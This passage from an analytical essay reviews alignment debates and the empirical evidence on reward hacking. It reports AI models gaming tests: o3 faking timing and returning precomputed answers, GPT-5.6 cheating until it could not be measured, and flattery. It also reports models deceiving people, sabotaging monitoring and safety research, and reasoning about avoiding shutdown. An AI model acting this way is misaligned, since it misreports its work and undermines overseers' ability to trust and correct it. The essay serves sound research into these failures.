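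Loosemore blamed the scenarios on a design he called "Canonical Logical AI". Such a machine stores its goals as explicit statements, in the same form as its beliefs, and chooses actions by calculating how well each would satisfy those goals. He preferred "swarm relaxation", in which many small units keep adjusting to one another until together they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. A goal in such a system has no single location.

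A host seating guests at a wedding weighs constraints in a similar way. She wants old friends together, feuding aunts apart and children near the door, and she will give up any one of these if it spoils too much else. A mind that made every decision this way would probably reject the dopamine drip, which satisfies one constraint very well but violates thousands of others. Loosemore argued that no human-level machine of the logical type existed, while the roughly seven billion people alive were working examples of swarm intelligence.

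The world's seven billion people are encouraging evidence of what is possible, but some of them have done terrible things to others while knowing that their victims objected. Spreading a goal over thousands of constraints helps only if enough of those constraints concern what people want. Loosemore predicted the direction of AI better than the people he criticised, because no line of code in a modern language model states its goal. This removes the danger of one badly written line, but it also means that programmers can't check the goal by reading the code.

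The version of *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* that Loosemore posted on LessWrong spends longer on "checking code", a safeguard that makes the machine ask its programmers before it acts. Yudkowsky had called such checks an extremely good idea but warned that a machine told to "maximize the satisfaction of the programmers with the code" might rewire the programmers' brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to check first would rewire their brains before checking. He accused Yudkowsky of quietly assuming that efficiency overrides every other instruction, and argued that designers could easily rank it lower.

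In Yudkowsky's example, the machine tries to maximize approval, so changing the programmers is a good way to get more of it. Loosemore's machine needs approval before it acts, so it has to leave the programmers alone until they say yes. Loosemore's safeguard is better, but the designers still have to define what counts as asking. A machine could meet that condition by getting permission to build some small medical robots, then use the robots to take control of the programmers. To rule this out, the designers have to make the machine tell people whatever they would want to know before they decide, which is much harder to define than a yes.

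### The genie knows, but doesn't care

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, had already answered a shorter version of Loosemore's argument in a 2013 essay, "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". He agreed that a superintelligence would understand its makers, perhaps better than they understood themselves, but argued that this understanding would come too late. Programmers start with a "seed", a fairly simple program that improves itself. They write the seed's goal when neither they nor the seed understand human values well, and the superintelligence that grows from it keeps that goal. When it later understands what they should have written, it has no reason to adopt that goal instead.

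Bensinger argued that programmers can't simply tell the seed to adopt human values once it is clever enough to understand them, because they have to write that instruction in code before the seed can interpret "human values". They would have to supply a test for recognising those values, and a mistake in the test would make the machine pursue the wrong thing. If they could write a reliable test, they would already have solved most of the problem.

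This is a good argument about a machine whose goal is written in code before it understands much. Bensinger treated the goal as separate from the machine's knowledge, so learning more could not change it. Loosemore expected the two to be mixed, so a machine that understood people better would also revise its goal. In 2013 nobody had built a machine that could show who was right.

### If AI can draw faces, can it learn values?

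By 2022, programs that learn from examples could produce convincing photographs of people who don't exist. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) used these programs to answer Yudkowsky's claim that value is so fragile that leaving out boredom could ruin the future. She argued that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet face generators hardly ever leave out the nose. She thought that someone writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, but that a system that learned values from a lot of data would make smaller errors of a different kind.

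Grace also asked how large an error would have to be before it mattered. People disagree about values, and the same person might reach different conclusions after long thought. Leaving the future to an AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse than leaving it to another person. She couldn't think of a utility function that was very close to a human one but still disastrous. But she allowed that the error might be enormous in one case, if training produced a system that understood its situation and only pretended to have the values its trainers were aiming for.

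The main reply was that drawing a typical face differs from finding the image that scores highest as a face. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* applies this to superintelligence, which would be well trained but would also search its model of the world for the best way to reach its goal.

The difference can be large even if the program that draws the faces never changes. Suppose one image in a million is a freak, which looks nothing like a face but which an automatic judge scores above every real face. A program draws *n* images at random and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that it keeps a freak is

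1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ.

| Images the program draws | Chance that it keeps a freak |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.1 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 63 per cent |
| 10,000,000 | more than 99.99 per cent |

Someone who looked at a few hundred of these images would probably conclude that the program had learned faces perfectly. The judge has a flaw that only a long search reveals. This example puts a number on Yudkowsky's old worry about smile detectors, but the number is invented, and a better judge might not have such a flaw.

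Defenders of the face argument answered that "the most facelike image" is ambiguous, since it could mean the most typical face or the image a judge scores highest. The generators start from a list of random numbers, and setting each to its most likely value gives a normal face, so a program that looks for the most typical example is safe. The trouble comes from searching for the highest score, and a designer can choose not to build a system that does this.

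Grace had made a more general case for that choice. Always picking the best action by some formula takes more computation than any real machine has, so every real system falls short, and many useful ones fall far short. She imagined a series of thermostats. The first turns the heating up and down, a better one also opens and closes the windows, and one near the far end builds a mining empire to keep the room at exactly 68 degrees. Customers would pay for the second and have good reason to avoid the one that builds a mining empire. Similarly, employers tend to prefer staff who follow the rules over staff who pursue the company's success in ways nobody foresaw.

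A reader might find the economic argument persuasive only up to a point, since the buyer of a ruthless system doesn't always suffer the consequences. Grace accepted this and expected somewhat more goal-seeking than would be good for society. Her examples show that a machine can be useful without searching very hard, but they leave open where the danger begins between the second thermostat and the last.

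Faces are also easier to judge than values. Nearly everyone can spot a missing nose, so people can tell when a face generator has gone wrong. Nobody can judge a plan for running an economy as reliably, and if people label some bad plans as good, a system trained on those labels will learn the mistake. Bostrom's false utopias would be labeled good, because people approve of them until they understand them.

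### What GPT-4 changed

OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023. It could answer ordinary ethical questions sensibly and usually did what people meant, even when their wording was loose. Later that year Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. Many people had already told them that GPT-4 refuted the idea of a machine too stupid to understand its instructions. Matthew Barnett thought this criticism was unfair, because MIRI had never held that idea, and he separated three achievements:

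- An AI *understands* human values if it can predict what people would approve of. It might still keep this to itself or lie about it.
- Programmers have *specified* human values if they have a function they can consult, which tells them how good any outcome is.
- An AI *cares* about human values if it acts to realise them.

Barnett argued that MIRI had expected specification to be hard, and that GPT-4 came close to providing it, because anyone could describe an outcome to it in words and ask whether that outcome was good. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about the answers, but he expected such answers to be about as reliable as an ordinary person's before long, and offered to bet on it.

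Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what humans would approve of. The hard part, he said, was getting something into its preferences. He had stressed the complexity of human wishes because it meant there was more to get in, which made this step harder. He compared progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need them but would still face its main obstacle.

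Bensinger expected preferences to be harder to get right than beliefs. He argued that reality "bites back" when a machine has a false belief, because a defect in its reasoning about people will usually damage its reasoning about chemistry or economics too. A machine with bad values may be just as good at chemistry, so general training makes its beliefs more accurate without moving its values closer to ours.

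One commenter answered that trainers can penalize bad behavior as heavily as factual errors if half of a system's training consists of examples of treating people well. Bensinger replied with a machine whose trainers want it to maximize diamonds, but whose actual goal is to calculate digits of pi. If it works out that producing diamonds will serve its own goal for now, it will earn the same scores as a machine that does want to maximize diamonds, so trainers can't use the scores to tell them apart. The reply depends on training having produced a machine that wants to calculate pi. It shows that good scores don't prove good values, but it gives no estimate of how often a machine with good scores has bad values.

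Another commenter doubted that knowing more about people favours good values even slightly. A machine with a better model of the world can represent both human values and bad goals more simply. Suppose each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves the chance that training produces it. If human values take 60 bits to describe and some bad goal takes 50, the bad goal is favoured by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. If a better model reduces these to 20 bits and 10 bits, the odds are the same. Better understanding would help only if it shortened the description of human values by more than it shortened the descriptions of the alternatives. That may well happen when a system learns mostly from human writing, but fluent answers about ethics don't prove that it has happened.

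### Did MIRI always say so?

Barnett and his critics were also arguing about history, and the early texts support both sides. Yudkowsky is right that he didn't expect a superintelligence to misunderstand people. In 2004 he already thought that choosing what an AI should want was easier than making it keep any chosen goal safely, and in his 2008 exchange with Legg he accepted that a hostile machine would predict people well. The title of Bensinger's essay distinguished knowing what people want from caring about it. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, in a passage Barnett quotes, warned that working out the intended goals was not enough and that designers must also build the system "to pursue them". It gave the example that people who learn why natural selection made sex pleasurable don't give up contraception.

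But Barnett is right that MIRI also presented specification as a serious, separate difficulty. Soares wrote in his paper on value learning that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk he used Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, where Mickey Mouse's broom overfills a cauldron. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and the first fault he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Yudkowsky had gone further in "Magical Categories", and it is hard to read him there as claiming that communication was the easy part. He called it the real problem, in contrast to the novice's idea of making an AI do what we want instead of following its own desires.

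In the same essay, Yudkowsky mocked the idea of making a chess player by showing a neural network the moves from winning and losing games. That line has aged badly too, because later programs such as AlphaZero learned to play superbly from the results of games against themselves, although they also searched ahead when choosing a move.

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* to prevent a misreading. It explains that the essay is about how much a superintelligence would have to value, and makes no claim about what it could understand. The note describes the essay's conclusion fairly, but it doesn't affect Barnett's more limited point, because he had agreed with that description before Yudkowsky wrote it.

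Bensinger defended the cauldron example in a similar way. He argued that even when the broom understands English and the task is small, it is hard to rank every possible state of the world so that a machine aiming for the top of the ranking fills the cauldron and does no harm elsewhere. Both this argument and the one about endlessly recounting a million paperclips apply to machines that aim for the top of a ranking. Barnett could reply that people ask GPT-4 for things every day without writing a ranking.

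Bensinger acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to use language as well as GPT-3 and GPT-4 so early, before it matched humans in general scientific ability. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a commenter's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If AI had come to understand language only when it was nearly that powerful, programmers could not have used that understanding to choose the seed's goal. Instead, it did so while people could still retrain it, switch it off and ask it to judge other systems. This removes a central assumption of the 2013 argument, although a machine can still understand what people want without being motivated to do it.

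How much this helps depends on how people use the judgements. One participant summed up Barnett's position as a very short program that calls GPT and asks it what's good, and Barnett accepted the summary. A critic replied that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers would be just as short, and nobody thinks that solves alignment. Someone else objected that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the situation, while a language model can be part of the system making the decision and follow the system's reasoning throughout.

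The reply about the stranger is good, but neither version is safe as a target for a powerful search. Barnett suggested that a machine could "hypothetically" maximize a function for judging outcomes. If GPT-4 is about as good a judge as a person, a machine that searches millions of strange plans for the one GPT-4 rates highest may find the equivalent of a freak image. The same judge could be very useful for vetoing a proposed plan, or for training a system that doesn't search so hard. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, since the wish about the burning building was supposed to capture only the judgements that *you* would make. That is a reasonable standard for a wish, but maximizing those judgements tests them much harder than the rescue does.

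Barnett later defended a stronger claim in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. He accepted that GPT-4 might be hiding its motives or predicting morality without caring about it, but found it more plausible that good behaviour generalizes as other things a model learns do. He added that this doesn't guarantee success with systems smarter than people. Several commenters on his earlier post had also wondered how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts. A language model that predicts what a helpful assistant would write is also writing it, so predicting a preference is harder to distinguish from fulfilling it than it was for an imagined genie. One reader who sided with MIRI was willing to grant that such models care about our preferences, but was unsure whether a powerful one would keep caring under pressure. He would have been more impressed if nobody could talk the models out of their rules.

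### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which relies much less on badly worded wishes than the early essays did. They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them, and that a system grown this way will come to want things related to its training only in complicated and unpredictable ways. They compare this to human appetites. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for finding energy-rich food, and we ended up inventing sweeteners that contain almost no energy.

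Loosemore's objection has little force against this version, because nobody gives the machine a sentence to misread and it could understand its makers completely. Soares had already written, in a remark Barnett quotes, that the "lion's share" of the problem was pointing powerful cognition "at anything at all". But the argument now rests on an empirical prediction about what training produces, and the stories about genies and brooms provide no evidence on it.

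Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) responded to the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published on the website of their company, Mechanize. Critics say the company's work will destroy the world, so the three have a stake in the answer, as do Yudkowsky and Soares. The charge that the story of doom is unfalsifiable still deserves an answer. If a machine with bad values would behave well until it was strong enough to win, then good behaviour today is very little evidence of good values, and a believer can explain away almost any reassuring result. But researchers can test parts of the story. They can train systems in which two goals earn the same reward and see which one emerges, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin, and they can look for hidden aims in a model's internal workings.

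*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts more of the book's premise. It agrees that alien motives would be dangerous in a system that pursues long-term goals of its own and optimizes extremely hard for them, and that even small flaws might be, but it argues that nobody needs to build such a system. An AI meant to follow instructions safely can have some odd tastes without endangering anyone, because its safety depends mostly on how it regards instructions and limits. People can trust an accountant who has very strange ideas about the ideal society if she is honest with the books and isn't trying to bring that society about. The analogy is weaker for a system with far more power than an accountant, because fewer people could stop it if it stopped respecting its limits.

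Developers now use a model's own understanding to help train it, which would not have been possible with Bensinger's seed. In a method called constitutional AI, a language model compares answers with a set of written principles, and its verdicts help to train the model. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a long new constitution for its Claude models. Much of it explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants, and it relies on good judgement more than on a long list of fixed rules. The constitution is roughly the instruction that Bensinger thought nobody could write, though it is written in ordinary English for a system that can read it.

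Anthropic also acknowledges in the constitution that its training methods are imperfect and that a model may not turn out as the document describes. A model would need to understand the constitution to score well in this training, but it might score well either because it has come to care about honesty or because it has learned which answers the grader will rate as honest.

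## Do trained systems fail in the ways the examples describe?

Researchers have recorded many trained systems that score highly without doing what their designers wanted, as the imagined machine does when it makes smiles instead of happy people. They have much weaker evidence that trained systems hold on to a single goal or gather power to reach it, and the paperclip example assumes both.

### A boat race and a list

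In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course. OpenAI had assumed that the points would reflect how well the program raced. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the program instead found a lagoon with three targets that kept reappearing, and drove round it in a large circle, timing each lap to hit the targets as they came back. The boat caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20 per cent higher than human players'.

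This is an outer alignment failure, because behaviour nobody wanted earned a very good score. A reasonable-looking proxy had a loophole that its designers overlooked, and a learning program found it by trial and error. The program had no concept of a race, so the case doesn't support the idea of a machine that understands what its makers want and ignores it. The failure also looked easy to correct, and OpenAI suggested having the program imitate human players or giving it a little human feedback.

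DeepMind (2020) treated the points for hitting targets as a *shaping reward*, which rewards intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour scores best, but designers can choose ones that don't. If the boat gained a point for every metre it moved closer to the finish line and lost a point for every metre it moved away, a lap of the lagoon would add nothing to its score, because the boat would end where it began. This works for a race because everybody agrees on what progress is, but nobody has a comparable measure of progress towards human happiness.

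Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, and her colleagues collected cases like this one under the name *specification gaming*, another term for reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes two more. A simulated body exploited a bug to slide along the ground instead of learning to walk. A simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball hovered in front of it instead, which fooled the human observer who judged whether it had succeeded. The claw is closer to the smiley-face case than the boat is, because its reward depended on how things looked to a person.

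A list of failures can't show how often systems fail, because it leaves out the systems that worked. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also describes most known examples as benign and says that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective.

Rogero's review includes a real counterpart to the story about the Army's tanks. Researchers trained a program to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays, but it learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans. The labels were right, but the program learned the wrong rule from them. The case therefore supports Yudkowsky's point about the smile detector, not his point about the machine that maximises the detector's output, although Rogero calls it reward hacking.

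### Pushing hard against a learned judge

Companies now routinely train language models using something like a smile detector. People say which of two answers they prefer, and a network called a *reward model* learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model rates highly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when answers are optimized too far against a reward model. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people to judge 100,000 pairs of answers. This model had six billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They trained smaller reward models on most of those judgements, used the small models to select answers, and then scored the selected answers with the large model.

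One way to select is *best-of-n sampling*. The language model writes *n* answers to a question and the small reward model keeps the one it rates highest. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of selection by a distance *d*, the square root of a standard measure of how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. For best-of-n it depends only on *n*:

d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

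They found that true quality, meaning the large model's rating, followed the curve

R = d(α − βd).

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the small model's mistakes catch up. A quality of zero is the average of the language model's ordinary answers. If α = 1 and β = 0.1, the curve looks like this:

| Distance *d* | True quality | Answers the model must write per question |
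|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | about 6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | about 150 |
| 3 | 2.1 | about 22,000 |
| 5 | 2.5 | about 200 billion |
| 10 | 0 | about 7 × 10⁴³ |

Quality peaks at d = α/2β = 5 and is back to zero at d = α/β = 10. These coefficients are only an illustration, and nobody could run the last two rows. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 answers, a distance of about 3.2. They had chosen the formula after looking at data for up to 1,000 answers, so its success at 60,000 was a real prediction. When they used reinforcement learning instead of best-of-n, quality also rose and later fell, but it followed

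R = d(α − β log d).

Ordinary noise in the small models' ratings would not explain the fall in quality. If each rating were true quality plus an unrelated random error, both normally distributed and equally variable, selecting answers rated two points higher would improve quality by only one point on average, but harder selection would never make the answers worse. Since quality did get worse, the small models must have made errors of another kind, such as giving very high ratings to certain bad answers, as Amodei and colleagues had warned.

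The experiment supports the part of the smiley-face story in which a proxy works well under weak pressure and fails under strong pressure. But the failure was gradual, and anyone checking the true rating could have anticipated it. A larger language model was also no better at exploiting the judge. A model with six billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but quality peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between the small model's rating and the true rating was nearly identical. The true rating also came from a network, so the experiment can't detect mistakes that this network shares with the smaller ones it was used to check.

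### What later work found

Some newer methods train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for true quality. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse. Training without a reward model therefore still relies on a proxy, because the recorded preferences stand in for what people want.

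Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is d², the best achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of K and log M).

Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from a thousand to a million doubles log M but raises the ceiling by only about 41 per cent. Pushing *K* far beyond log M adds nothing and risks exploiting the judge's mistakes. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

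Shane Legg blamed the tank failure on too few photographs. The new formula suggests that more data helps, though slowly. The theory behind it assumes that people choose the comparisons before knowing which answers the system will have to choose among. In Hibbard's 2004 design, people continued to correct the machine as it encountered new things, so the same limit may not apply.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved that the loss from using a proxy grows as the proxy's errors increase and as developers weaken the penalty for moving away from the original model. Averaging the ratings of several reward models helps, and under certain assumptions the remaining error shrinks with the square root of their number, so 100 models would leave about a tenth of the error of one. But averaging can't remove a mistake that all the models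 share. If people tend to prefer flattering answers, every reward model trained on their choices is likely to learn the same preference.

None of these experiments comes close to a catastrophe. When Gao's curve returns to zero, the selected answers are only as good as ordinary ones. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* considers objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the machine brings them about, and argues that the danger comes with much greater ability. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. But a superintelligent robot that maximizes some random function of its camera images would do everything in its power to produce the images with the highest score, and the world that produced them would probably look nothing like ours.

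The paper states conditions under which almost any fixed objective of this kind leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough. To prevent this, designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's ability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable, much as stopping near the peak of Gao's curve does.

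This proof puts the paperclip argument in mathematical form and supports the claim that extraordinary competence is what makes a slightly wrong goal dangerous. It also shares that argument's main weakness, because it assumes an agent that knows its environment and always picks the plan with the highest expected score. The boat and the language models did a much weaker kind of search, finding loopholes close to what they already did.

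### Flattery and goblins

In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it made the model too flattering. This failure closely resembles the smiley-face example. Training that rewards answers people like will tend to reward compliments as well as good advice, and compliments are often easier to produce.

The case is more like Yudkowsky's euphoria drug than his mannequins, since the people were real and some of them presumably enjoyed the praise. It supports his claim that approval is a poor substitute for what is good for someone. But people noticed the problem and OpenAI withdrew the update, which could not happen in his story.

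A case from 2026 is closer to the smiley-face example. According to Rogero, several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins far too often, and OpenAI traced this to a reward model it had built to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model gave higher ratings to answers that mentioned these creatures. Models trained on those ratings mentioned them more, and OpenAI then used some of their answers to train other models, which spread the behavior.

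Nobody at OpenAI wanted goblins, just as the engineers in Yudkowsky's story did not want molecular smileys. In both cases, a learned model gave high scores to something its designers did not intend, and a system optimized for those scores produced it. The goblins are good evidence that this mechanism operates in commercial systems. They do not show that a system would sacrifice everything else to produce whatever scores highest, because the models still answered questions.

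### Cheating by models that can explain the rules

Recent language models can often recognise that they are doing something wrong, which the boat-racing program could not. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, describes tests of OpenAI's o3 on programming and AI research tasks.

In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed and returned that instead of doing the calculation. The program also interfered with the timing so that it appeared to run almost instantly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its cheating was what the user intended.

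METR also tried adding instructions to one task in which o3 often cheated. It ran each version 20 times and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat:

| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to cheat, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 19 |
| Do not cheat | 16 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| Take no shortcuts, because the result will help research on Alzheimer's disease | 14 |

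With only 20 runs each, the differences between these versions could easily be chance. But with every instruction, most runs involved cheating, so better wording would not have solved the problem. This supports Bensinger's distinction between knowing what people want and caring about it, at least as a description of how a system behaves.

The table overstates how often o3 cheated in general, because METR picked a task on which it cheated a lot. Across METR's broad collection of software tasks, an earlier version of o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs. On a smaller set of research tasks, where the model could often read the scoring program, cheating was more than 43 times as common. METR thought it might have missed some cases. It also said that o3 might have treated the tasks as a game in which unusual solutions were welcome, and might have recognised the Alzheimer's story as contrived. Human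 testers had a financial reason to score well, and METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way, though they had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

These models received no reward during METR's tests. METR's interpretation is that cheating was rewarded in training and that o3 continued to do it in similar situations. That would make it a learned habit, like the CoinRun agent's running to the right. A model deliberately seeking a high score would behave in much the same way on these tasks, so the cheating alone doesn't show whether o3 was following a habit or pursuing a score.

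A year later, cheating had begun to interfere with the measurements themselves. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the estimate comes from more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depended mostly on what to do with those runs:

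| How METR counts a run with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | more than 270 hours | not reported |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of the model's ability. METR's test score is a proxy for ability, much as call length was a proxy for good service, and it stopped being informative when the model found other ways to raise it. METR could see the cheating and still couldn't tell how capable the model was, whereas the thought experiments mostly imagine people who discover too late what their machine is aiming at.

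METR found the openness of the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. It thought that if OpenAI's monitoring picked up cheating and attempts to conceal it, the monitoring would probably also pick up something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR added that it might become more worried if later models appeared to behave much better, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It explained in its 2025 post that if developers punish a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the training rewards both honest work and cheating that the monitor misses. METR would rather developers fix the scoring program each time they find an exploit.

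The smiley-face machine similarly gives no warning while it is weak. By METR's argument, a model can reach that situation in a more ordinary way, without planning a betrayal, if many rounds of training remove the visible failures first.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

In both thought experiments, the danger grows with the machine's intelligence. The evidence that this happens in trained systems is mixed. Rogero describes exploits that need more steps and planning than earlier ones, so cheating has become more sophisticated, but it is less clear whether it has become more frequent. He cites a study by the software company Cursor in which more capable models generally cheated more, except for the GPT models, and a benchmark that showed the same pattern, except for the Claude models. In a third comparison, more capable models cheated less.

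Rogero wrote his review for MIRI, which has long argued that advanced AI is dangerous, and to his credit he reports the result that least fits MIRI's view. The studies used different tasks and didn't all count the same things as cheating. In the Cursor study, another AI model examined 731 attempts by one Claude model to fix software and judged that 63 per cent of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Looking up a known fix is often a good way to do the job at work, but it counts as cheating here because the test was meant to measure whether the model could work out the fix itself.

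Harder tasks may contribute to cheating as much as better models do. According to Rogero, models that behaved honestly on the standard tasks in one benchmark sometimes cheated on harder versions. A system that can earn its reward honestly has less to gain from a loophole. This is consistent with the early part of the smiley-face story, when the machine still pleases people.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

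In November 2025 Anthropic published a study suggesting that learning to cheat can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. As Rogero summarises it, models that learned to reward hack became far more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage research on AI safety. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

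If the result holds up, an outer alignment failure can cause something like an inner one. The reward was faulty because it reinforced cheating, and the model then learned to do harmful things that the reward had not specifically reinforced. This supports the squiggle maximizer story more than the paperclip story, since nobody gave the model a goal of sabotage. The result doesn't show that the model had acquired one fixed goal, though.

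The most successful remedy in the study was *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still cheats and earns the reward, but it now has permission to cheat, and its other misbehaviour becomes less common. Rogero notes that researchers don't understand well why this works, that later work has found gaps in it, and that Anthropic's researchers recommend it only as one protection among several.

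The remedy also bears on Alex Turner's claim that a reward shapes a system without becoming its goal. Training rewards the same cheating whether or not the model is given permission to cheat, but the resulting models behave differently in other situations. No one could have predicted this difference from the reward formula alone.

### Looking for the drive to gain power

The paperclip machine also gathers resources and resists being switched off. The closest recorded behaviour is probably the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face. Rogero writes that the models apparently did this to cheat on tests.

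One incident can't show whether training generally pushes models in this direction. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) looked for a trend by asking one seven-billion-parameter language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, the same 76 questions at 16 stages of its training. Another AI model judged whether the answers expressed reasoning associated with, for example, avoiding shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted behaviour.

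After learning to imitate example answers, the model expressed such reasoning on 25 per cent of the questions. Training on people's preferences raised this to 38 per cent. The developers then used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The rate reached 46 per cent early in this stage but had fallen to 12 per cent by the end. Between the start and end of the stage, the model stopped expressing the reasoning on 13 questions and began expressing it on only three. In a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, the rate fell from 36 per cent to 22 per cent.

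The early peak is doubtful. When Alparslan and colleagues had a second AI model judge the same answers, the two judges agreed on only 55 per cent of them at the peak, little better than chance. They agreed on 88 per cent at the end, which makes the final decline more believable, although agreement is more likely when nearly all the answers are innocent.

The study counts against a simple version of instrumental convergence, in which any training towards a goal makes a system more inclined to seek survival and resources. It has little bearing on Bostrom's version, which was about an agent with a lasting goal and a real opportunity to gain resources. A model solving a short mathematics problem gains nothing by controlling more of the world, so training never rewards it for trying. The study also recorded what a model wrote in response to questions, which may differ from what it would do.

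### A steady wrong goal, or a mess?

A paperclip maximizer is extremely consistent. Every action it takes serves the same purpose, including the actions people hate. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the mistakes of real models look like that, or whether the models simply behave erratically. They separated each model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

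Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question 30 times. Its error is all bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, but much of it is variance if the wrong answers are scattered. Hägele and colleagues called the share of error due to variance the model's *error-incoherence*. A paperclip maximizer would score near zero on this measure because it would consistently err in the same direction.

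The researchers tested several models from 2025 on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about safety. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their errors were. Even on a single question, longer attempts were less consistent with one another than shorter ones. Larger models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were about as incoherent or more so. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

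A model can become more incoherent while behaving less randomly, because incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance. For example, a small model might have a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, while a large model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2. The large model has less of both kinds of error, but variance's share is 67 per cent, up from 40 per cent. Something similar happened when Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got bigger, bias fell faster than variance, which means they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

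Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They point out that very few possible networks would consistently optimize one fixed objective. The objection to the counting argument about human values applies here too, since training doesn't pick networks at random, and companies work hard to make their models better at following long plans. A better reason to expect accidents is that small mistakes accumulate over a long task unless something corrects them. Averaging many attempts at a question reduced the variance, but a machine acting in the world usually can't undo an action and average it with others.

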